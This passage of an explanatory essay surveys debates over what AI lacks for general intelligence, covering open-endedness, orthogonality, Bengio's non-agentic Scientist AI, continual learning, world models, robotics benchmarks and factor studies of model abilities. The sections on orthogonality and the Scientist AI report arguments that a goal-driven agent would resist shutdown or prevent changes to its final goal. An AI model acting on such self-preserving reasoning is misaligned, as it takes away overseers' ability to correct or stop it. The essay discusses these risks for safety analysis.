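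Sutton also argues that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own results. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he says the good parts of a model's output come from the material it learned from, while the truly novel parts go beyond that material. His criticism is reasonable for a model that only imitates text, but it applies less to one whose answers a proof checker or a set of tests can evaluate.

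Patel objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that learning by imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it, so a language model could be part of the kind of agent Sutton wants. In a lecture at MIT, Sutton was a little less categorical than his description of language models as a "dead end" suggests, saying it remained to be seen whether an opposing approach would eventually supersede them. The Tech's report of the lecture describes language models as both an example of and a counterexample to "The Bitter Lesson", because they use enormous computation but also rely on human knowledge.

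### Problems that never run out

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that a superhuman system must keep making discoveries without end. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

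Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose a system designs aircraft and a student has studied the first 10 designs. When she predicts later designs, her error might be 2 for the 20th and 5 for the 40th, so the designs are getting more surprising. After she has studied 30, her error for the 40th falls to 3, so she has learned from the earlier designs. If this pattern continues, the system is open-ended for her. It wouldn't be open-ended for a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien engineer who already knew them all.

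A television showing random static fails the test because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the observer keeps being surprised, but the old channels don't help her predict the next one. An agent that looked only for surprises could get stuck watching these channels, and one that favoured medium difficulty would likewise keep guessing coin tosses.

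By this definition, a model trained on a fixed body of data isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that data. Hughes and colleagues allow that some fixed dataset might produce a superhuman system, but they think it unlikely that anyone could collect one efficiently in advance, because people rarely record in full how an idea developed. An AI system would do better to follow the scientific method, proposing ideas and testing them against evidence.

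Part of the argument depends on reading more into "superhuman" than its definition supports. Hughes and colleagues use the word for a system that beats every human at a wide range of tasks. Such a system could stop improving once it reached that level, so the definition doesn't require endless discovery, though endless discovery may well be the easiest way to get there.

Their examples are better evidence that an agent needs a growing supply of problems than that it must set its own goals. AlphaGo counts as open-ended only within Go, and its objective was always to win. AdA, an agent trained in simulated three-dimensional worlds, had 25 billion task variations available, but the training system chose the ones that would teach it most. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month because the tasks weren't rich enough and the network wasn't big enough.

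POET provides the best evidence that the supply of problems matters. It trains many agents, pairs each with an environment that gradually changes, and sometimes moves an agent from one environment to another. The agents eventually solved environments that direct training couldn't solve, and a developer could hardly have guessed which earlier environments would help them do so. But POET's evolutionary algorithm produced the environments, so the agents did not set their own goals.

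Hughes and colleagues expected that the gains from scaling up training on passively collected data would soon level off. Since then, AI laboratories have turned increasingly to reinforcement learning, where a model gains new experience by trying things. This partly answers the objection, but developers still have to come up with the tasks.

Language models may be able to help with that too. Hughes and colleagues describe Voyager, in which a language model proposes its own next tasks in the game Minecraft and stores the skills that work, without any change to its weights. They think this is possible because models have learned from human text what people find interesting. FunSearch, another of their examples, uses a language model to vary computer programs, keeps the better ones, and has found new results in pure mathematics. In both cases engineers built the loop of proposing and selecting,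 but much of the judgement about what to try came from the model's ordinary training.

### Ends from outside

An agent could choose everything it learns without ever choosing a final goal, which is something it pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

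Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that developers would find it easy to give a superintelligence the goal they had in mind.

If Bostrom is right, a system can take its final goal from people without being any less intelligent. Intelligence may even give it a reason to keep that goal. If an agent wants to count sand and expects to prefer poetry next year, it can foresee that it will count less sand, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom applies this only to final goals and expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals all the time. He also describes cases where an agent would benefit from changing a final goal. For example, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal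 so that others who could inspect its goals would trust it.

One objection, in *The domain of orthogonality*, is that moral truths might motivate anyone who understands them, which would rule out many combinations of high intelligence and terrible goals. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those truths. Even if he is wrong, the objection would only show that high intelligence leads to good goals, not that a system needs an extra ability to choose them in order to become intelligent.

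However, orthogonality is compatible with autotelic learning. The sand-counting agent would still have to decide whether to study beaches or build better counting machines, and it might gain a lot by practising whatever it was learning fastest.

### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that wouldn't pursue goals. This "Scientist AI" would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It would learn how far to trust its own answers, so it would have metacognitive monitoring without goal setting.

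They argue that such a system could even design experiments. One way is to calculate how much information each experiment is expected to yield. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. An experiment with a 50% chance of a positive result under either theory would give no information about which is right. If the chance is 90% under one theory and 10% under the other, the experiment yields about 0.53 bits on average, out of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. The system can rank the experiments without wanting to know the answer, and people can decide which to carry out.

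This is very close to choosing what to learn next. Bengio and colleagues reject a system that acts on the world to get what it wants, but they do not need to reject one that can identify a promising question. A defender of autotelic learning could accept that and still object that some things have to be learned by practice. A Scientist AI could explain how to ride a bicycle, but its explanation would not give a robot the skill. Sutton and Javed would add that a system waiting for other people's data will fall behind a changing world.

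Bengio and colleagues avoid giving AI systems goals mainly for safety. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it usually can't achieve the goal afterwards. It might also pursue a version of the goal that its developers never intended. These dangers can arise even when people set the agent's ultimate goals, and letting it invent its own could increase them. Hughes and colleagues, who favour open-ended systems, acknowledge that such systems are increasingly unpredictable by design and often have no clear objective for a developer to correct.

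But Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency, so a Scientist AI that only answered questions would not be fully general. They also concede that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out its answers and telling it what happened. The person would supply the goal and this simple loop, and the system would work out the actions using the understanding it already had.

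## The case that the missing piece is memory, a world model or experience

Anyone who turned a Scientist AI into an agent would have to tell it what happened after each action. Today's models can use such a report while it is in their context window, but reading it doesn't change their weights. Some researchers think this inability to learn from experience is AI's main limitation, more important than any weakness at understanding other minds or monitoring its own thinking. Others think AI mainly lacks a model of how the physical world works, and they doubt a system can get one from text.

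### Why new learning overwrites old

Continual learning means picking up lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing the old ones. Neural networks are bad at this because they store different pieces of knowledge in the same weights.

Suppose a tiny network predicts the wait at a café by adding two weights, one for lunchtime and one for rain. It first trains only on wet lunchtimes, when the wait is 20 minutes, which sets both weights to 10. Then it trains only on dry lunchtimes, when the wait is 30 minutes. These predictions don't use the rain weight, so training leaves it at 10 and raises the lunchtime weight to 30. The network now gets dry lunchtimes right but predicts 40 minutes for a wet one.

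The network could have fitted both facts exactly with a lunchtime weight of 30 and a rain weight of −10, since rain keeps customers away. But training on the new data didn't penalise mistakes about wet lunchtimes. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, and first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that it may affect larger language models more.

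One remedy is to mix old examples with new ones. If the café network trained on wet and dry lunchtimes alternately, it would settle on 30 and −10. Developers of large models do this too, but they have to go back over old data whenever the model needs to learn something new.

Another remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a few new ones alongside them. Suppose one layer of a network is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 × 8 and the other 8 × 4,096, which together contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. But such a small addition can make only fairly simple changes, so the method works for small updates and not for large new skills.

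The brain seems to combine both remedies. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote his doctorate on the hippocampus. In Y Combinator's interview *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough* (April 2026), he says the brain replays important episodes during sleep to fit new knowledge into what it already has. DeepMind borrowed the idea in 2013 for a program that learned Atari games partly by replaying its past attempts.

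### Six months in a context window

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a major obstacle to general intelligence, and Sutskever agreed on the podcast some months later. People often say that a new employee isn't worth the trouble for the first six months. She becomes useful by learning how the organisation works and which mistakes she tends to make, but a model with frozen weights starts each job without having learned anything from the previous ones.

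Patel himself gives the best reply to this, which is that a model with a long enough context window could keep the whole six months in view. An employee who reads and writes 20,000 words a day gets through about 27,000 tokens, or about 3.4 million over 125 working days, and several models in early 2026 already had windows of one or two million. But people also learn at work by watching and listening, and Hassabis estimates that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, 1,000 hours at work would take 3 billion tokens.

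A model can also look things up in stored notes, which is how chatbots remember their users. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling such systems further will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims only that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. That could be true even if the models were not generally intelligent.

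Patel doubts that a growing record can replace learning. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he argues that having to compress their experience helps people find the general pattern. A model that keeps everything in its context is under less pressure to compress, and whatever it works out is lost when the session ends unless someone incorporates it into the weights. Patel estimates that laboratories spend 30–50% of their computation on running models for users, and he finds it bizarre that this experience does so little to improve the models.

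His objection is strongest for a model that must learn from millions of users at once, because no context window could hold all their records. An agent with one job needs much less context. However, written notes leave out whatever nobody can put into words. Engineers in the 1970s ran into this problem when they asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked whatever the doctors had learned from seeing patients but couldn't state. A model can pick up some unstated patterns from raw examples in its context, but these take up far more room than notes.

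Researchers have made some progress on learning in the weights themselves. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a large frozen model. The small network updates its weights during use whenever something surprising happens. In November 2025, Google followed with Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network learn at different speeds.

Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But in April 2026 Hassabis called the problem unsolved and compared current methods to duct tape. In October, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* still described models that don't automatically update with new information.

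Sutton and Javed, whose company Oak Lab is trying to build a mind that never stops learning, are more confident. They call forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their approach draws on an algorithm called continual backprop, which occasionally resets a few of a network's least useful units so that they can learn something new. In experiments that Sutton and his colleagues published in 2024, this kept fairly small networks able to learn through long series of tasks. Staying able to learn differs from remembering, but a method that resets only the units a network hardly uses might help with both.

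A system that learned from everything it met would absorb mistakes, and malicious users could teach it to be racist, so it would have to judge what was worth keeping. Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a model should store only the important things, as the brain does (Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). Titans already does this crudely, using surprise as the signal for what to store. Better versions would look rather like metacognitive monitoring, so people who want memory and people who want metacognition may end up building some of the same things.

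### Predicting the gist of what happens next

Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 hours of supervised practice, and many then pass the test. Waymo's self-driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still sometimes drives in circles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, attributes this kind of difference to what the learner already knows. A seventeen-year-old has spent years learning how objects move and what happens when they collide, so she already has a world model and only needs to add driving to it.

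Richens and colleagues proved that any sufficiently competent agent contains a world model, so hardly anybody disputes that performance requires one. LeCun's claim is about design. He thinks neither predicting text nor predicting video pixel by pixel will produce a good enough world model.

Predicting every pixel of a video is a problem because most pixels don't matter. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree, and the ball covers 100 pixels while the leaves cover 100,000. Reducing the error on each leaf pixel by 0.001 lowers the network's total error by 100, the same as reducing the error on each ball pixel by 1. Training therefore pushes the network strongly towards modelling the leaves, even though it can never predict them exactly, because their movements depend on gusts of wind that the video doesn't show.

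LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, E, turns each scene into a summary, which is a list of numbers. A predictor, P, takes the summary of the present scene, along with any action, and predicts the summary of the next one. Training reduces this error:

Error = distance between P(E(now), action) and E(next)

The encoder can leave out the leaves, since including them would make the next summary harder to predict. Leaving out the ball would help less, because its path is predictable. But the encoder could also give every scene the same summary, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. Meta's video versions prevent this in practice by computing E(next) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training doesn't directly adjust to make the prediction easier.

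Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. A person gives the robot a picture of the result they want. For various sequences of movements, the system predicts a summary of the result, then picks the sequence whose summary is closest to that of the picture. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process. Transformer reports in its article on the critics of scaling that the robot could move objects it had never seen before.

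This is impressive for so little robot data, but this kind of planning has so far worked only for fairly short and specific tasks. Supporters suspect that language models are unreliable at long tasks because they have a poor grasp of cause and effect. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to extend this kind of planning to many more tasks, and in theory to situations that aren't physical, such as launching a product in a new market. It is harder to see what the summary should contain in those situations, because a product launch might take a year to show which details mattered, whereas a video shows the next scene a fraction of a second later.

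### Language models with a robot's body

If language models lack a usable model of the physical world, they should do badly at controlling a robot. Until recently, this prediction looked right. In Google's 2022 SayCan system, a language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag, but it needed other software to move the robot. Earlier in 2026, the publication Transformer could still write that language models can't drive a car.

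In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, and people soon used it to slice cucumbers and drive a car round a parking lot. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that Astra can specify exact positions for a robot's gripper, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions. Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a simulated test of 42 tasks, ahead of models designed for robots.

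Astra's lead partly reflected the choice of tasks. It did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as fitting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite pattern. A couple more tasks that needed precise movements might have put another model first, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*.

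In November, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested nine general-purpose models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for themselves. Artificial Analysis then tested them in scenes with new layouts and lighting.

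The best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It scored 71.0 out of 100 when partial successes counted, against 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months older. All nine got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and that they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. The models were especially bad at grasping. Whenever a robot lifted a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between its palms.

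These results strongly suggest that language models have useful information about physical space. A model that can guide a robot through an unfamiliar warehouse must represent a good deal about where things are and what effects the robot's movements will have. The practice runs also show that a model can prepare for new scenes by writing notes, without any change to its weights.

The failures at grasping fit LeCun's view fairly well, because few people write down how a sock folds or a plate slips. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile. The models could presumably explain what "fragile" means but couldn't use that to apply the right amount of force.

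The software between the model and the robot may be responsible for some of this, though. A company called Robocurve tested whether Astra could stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five attempts out of ten and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded every time, in a median of four minutes.

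Roboticists disagree about what will happen next. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks a single large model could eventually both reason and move well. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, thinks Astra is too slow and reacts too poorly to sudden changes to take over the field. Even if Shen is right, adding a small local model for quick movements might be enough, much as the separate controller kept the humanoid balanced. This would be a much more modest addition than the one LeCun has in mind.

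### Hassabis's list

Hassabis takes a position between LeCun and the defenders of scaling. When Y Combinator asked him in April 2026 what was missing, he named continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency, all of which he thought AGI would need. He put the odds at about 50-50 between existing techniques providing these through scaling and incremental innovation, and one or two big ideas still being missing. In January he had told Kantrowitz that, if pushed, he would expect to need the big ideas, so he seems to have moved slightly towards scaling.

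He disagrees with LeCun that large models are a dead end. He is sure they will be part of the answer, and the only question he considers open is whether they are a key component of AGI or the whole of it. He agrees with LeCun that the physical world is important but takes a different approach to it. According to Semafor, he said in May 2026 that models that generate video could be the key to both general-purpose robots and AGI. LeCun thinks that generating video wastes effort on detail.

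Neither theory of mind nor metacognition appears on Hassabis's list by name. Consistency probably depends partly on metacognition, since a system that noticed its own mistakes would make fewer of them. He also has a test of invention, in which he would ask a system for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, and the result would have to be as good as Go. He said in April that current systems couldn't do this. But he allowed that a brilliant person using them might manage it, in which case nothing would be missing from the systems themselves. The test also supplies the goal, so a system could pass it without setting a goal for itself.

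By October, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he says he is "updating nearer and nearer". His forecast doesn't show whether he now thinks scale will be enough or expects somebody to find the missing ideas soon.

### Whether any list is right

LeCun objects to the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve. One of his examples is the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Suppose each fibre can only be on or off, and the brain has to sort the resulting patterns into two categories. With three fibres there are 8 patterns and 2^8 = 256 ways to sort them. With ten fibres there are 2^1,024 ways,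 a number with 309 digits. With a million fibres there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways, and a brain could learn only a tiny fraction of them.

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those sortings are random, and no machine of any feasible size could learn them either. Hassabis replied publicly in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. His reply holds if general intelligence requires only a very wide range of tasks. But someone still has to choose that range, and people naturally choose tasks that matter to humans.

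The same worry applies to lists of faculties. The existing lists come from studies of people, who all have much the same kind of brain, and a machine's abilities may divide along other lines. Hassabis compares the context window to human working memory, but people can hold about seven digits in working memory, while a context window can hold about 25 novels. A person would have to store those novels in long-term memory. So GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' test partly because the test divides memory where the human brain does. The humanoid tests show something similar. Nearly everyone who can find their way across a warehouse can also pick up a sock, so nobody would have thought to list the two as separate abilities.

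Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind because, as he said in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, the brain is "the only existence proof we have" that general intelligence is possible. This is a good reason to start from people. A system that could do everything the brain does would certainly be general enough, and researchers who work from a list of human abilities are at least less likely to forget one that matters. But from one example, they can learn only that a set of abilities is sufficient. To find out which of those abilities a general intelligence could do without, they would need a second example that was built differently.

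## Whether abilities in AI models rise together or separately

Lists of mental abilities based on people may not fit machines, but researchers can now compare hundreds of language models. If a model that is better at mathematics is nearly always better at everything else too, scaling probably improves most abilities at once, and there is less reason to think that theory of mind or metacognition needs separate work. If some ability lags while the others improve, there is more reason to work on it separately.

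### From correlations to components

Psychologists have studied the same question in humans since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the pattern.

Suppose many models take three tests, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.8, where 1 means that two scores move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes 3 in total. Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this variance as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here the best choice is to weight the tests equally, at 1/√3 each, and the variance of the sum is:

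(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The 6 comes from counting each of the three pairs twice. This first component accounts for 2.6 of the 3 units of variance, or 87%. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 33%.

Now add a fourth test that correlates at only 0.1 with the others, and then a fifth that correlates at 0.8 with the fourth and 0.1 with the first three:

| Tests | First component | Second component |
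|---|---|---|
| Three | 87% | 7% |
| Four | 65% | 25% |
| Five | 53% | 35% |

The models are the same in every row, so the size of the "general" component depends heavily on which tests the researchers include. A common rule of thumb makes this worse by keeping a component only if it captures more variance than one test does (more than 1). The second component captures 0.98 with four tests, so the rule drops it, but 1.73 with five, so the rule keeps it. An ability that only one test measures can therefore disappear from the results even if it is almost independent of the others.

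Factor analysis, a closely related method, is designed to separate what the tests share from the quirks and errors of each one.

### The first studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors (comprehension, predicting text and reasoning) explained 82% of the variance. Bigger models tended to be better at all three. But models trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. This suggests that a change in training can improve one ability while weakening another, although 29 models is a small sample and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly.

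In 2024, Ilić and Gignac reported a much stronger common factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They compared 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. One general factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in studies of people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

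Part of the difference from people may come from the tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and random error hides correlations less in longer tests. The tests were also fairly similar, and none measured spatial ability, for example, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor general intelligence.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, linked the common factor to training computation. They compared the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight tests. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. Within a family, each tenfold increase in training computation added roughly the same amount to the first component. The families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computation into ability.

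Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would do at agent tasks. This is good evidence for scaling, because ordinary test scores were enough to predict performance on agent tasks, which look very different from multiple-choice questions.

Burnell found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one, and the two results are hard to reconcile. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicts arise partly because the tests don't cover most of what matters about intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests with that coverage for people, and AI may need different ones.

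### Why everything might rise together

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a common factor. Suppose half the models in a study are old and average 30 on each of two tests, while the other half are new and average 70. Within each generation, the standard deviation is 10 and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all the models, the gap between generations accounts for 400 of the 500 units of variance in each test, so the tests correlate at 0.8. With three such tests, the first component would explain 87% of the variance, the same as before.

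Epoch AI, a research group, combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, it warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tries to correct for this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Across 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the first component explained 90% of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each test, it still explained 77%. So models that did well for their date on one test tended to do so on the others.

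Model size might explain much of the remaining correlation between abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor studies mistake a model's scale for a capability, and that separating the two gives a simpler description and better predictions. This is consistent with the claim by defenders of scaling that scale improves everything, but it means the common factor may reveal little about how abilities relate in models of the same size.

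A more fundamental uncertainty is whether developers improve one ability or many. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after Google released Gemini 3, contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Expensive cars similarly tend to have better brakes and better stereos than cheap cars, though fitting better brakes doesn't improve the stereo.

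Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but Epoch AI's analysis offers a small clue. The first component explained about half the variance. The second was of borderline statistical significance, and models scored high on it if they did well on agent tasks but less well on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models became very good at that kind of work without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

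Epoch AI acknowledges that this is weak evidence for the contingent world. If that view is right, though, an ability can form a separate dimension and still improve with ordinary training on the right tasks. Anthropic didn't need a new kind of mechanism to make Claude good at agent tasks. So a lag in theory of mind would show that developers need to work on it, but not whether it needs a special design.

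A common factor also doesn't have to correspond to one thing inside a model. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small, unrelated skills. If each of three tests uses 100 equally important skills, and any two tests share 80 of them, the tests correlate at 0.8 and the first component again accounts for 87% of the variance. Such overlap could easily occur in language models, since most use similar designs and learn from much the same internet text.

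Developers may also train for the tests. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind note that many of the best tests are public, so the questions can end up in the training data. Preparing a model for twenty public tests would raise all twenty scores, so the common factor would partly measure preparation.

### Signs of separate abilities

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is the recent change most likely to have weakened the common factor, because these models improved much more at some tasks than at others. Krakauer's results appear to show this weakening. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward.

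The later figure, however, comes from four models. Four models with random scores on four unrelated tests would typically give a first component of around 60%, so 64% is too close to chance to support a conclusion. Krakauer describes such small-sample results as provisional.

Krakauer also subtracts the common factor from the five test scores and finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. But the subtraction itself could produce that average. The common factor weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and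 programming, are more interesting.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists normally use on people: finding the missing piece of a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning.

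The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on general benchmarks, so even these unusual tests mostly followed general ability. The picture version of the pattern test was the exception, correlating at only 0.09, but with ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

If the exception is real, it probably has more to do with visual perception than with reasoning. Models generally did worse when given a task as an image, while people found the pattern test easier in pictures than in text.

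The card-sorting test comes closest to measuring metacognitive control, because the player has to notice that a rule has stopped working and look for another. Models did better on it than on the other two tests. When working from images, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They stopped following it or returned to a rule that had already failed.

The common factor looks less general when people are compared with models. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly on both kinds of test.

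*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives each model and each group of people four scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted missing scores far better than a single scale did. It put the best models of summer 2026 above every group of people on science, but below human experts on abstract puzzles.

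The four axes are not very reliable, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test. Repeated runs of the analysis agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were worse than the average person at abstract puzzles.

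### The abilities that nobody included

These studies name no dedicated test of theory of mind or metacognition. Agent tasks require a model to pursue a goal that a person has chosen, so they don't test whether it can set its own. The common factor therefore can't show whether any of the three disputed capacities rises with other abilities. At most, it makes that a reasonable guess, because so many other abilities rise together.

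In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a DeepMind contest on the data science platform Kaggle. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, including metacognition and social cognition. Entrants had a month to design a test and try it on leading models.

Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners in the executive-functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-creator zxsimon, describes a game in which the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Partway through, the target changes. In one run, Claude Haiku showed monitoring without control when it wrote that starting the farm had been a critical mistake but kept building it, reasoning that it had to finish what it had started.

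In another game, Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn, then spent about ten turns confirming that the alternatives were worse. By the time it committed to that match-up, the rules were about to change. All five people who tested the games found them trivial.

Haiku and Qwen3-30B are fairly small models, so larger models might well avoid these particular failures. zxsimon doesn't claim that the games predict how well a model will do real work, and worries that the models might have played better with a differently worded prompt.

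*Prajna-Bench* (2026), by an entrant in the metacognition track, reports scores for seven models on 100 items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, GPT-5.4 second with 0.53, and the small open-weight model Gemma-3-27B last with 0.30. The order roughly follows general ability, as a defender of scaling would expect.

But seven models and one test are too few to show whether metacognition is a separate dimension. The example with four tests shows why one test isn't enough. A convincing study would need several tests each of metacognition and theory of mind, run on dozens of models of similar age and size. The contest's entrants each designed and scored their own test, so their results don't form such a study, even together.

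### Averages and zeros

When a model's abilities are uneven, its overall score depends on how much the averaging method lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose one system scores 90% at one ability and 10% at another, while a second system scores 50% at both. Both have an ordinary average of 50%. But the uneven system's geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is only 30%. Its harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, is 18%. The even system's geometric and harmonic means are both 50%.

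All three belong to one family. For *n* scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

Mean = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average and −1 gives the harmonic mean, while the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0. The lower *p* is, the more a weakness counts. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes the average over every value of *p* from −1 to 1. He applied this to the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for GPT-4 and GPT-5 (his ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total given earlier):

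| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's score | 7% | 24% |

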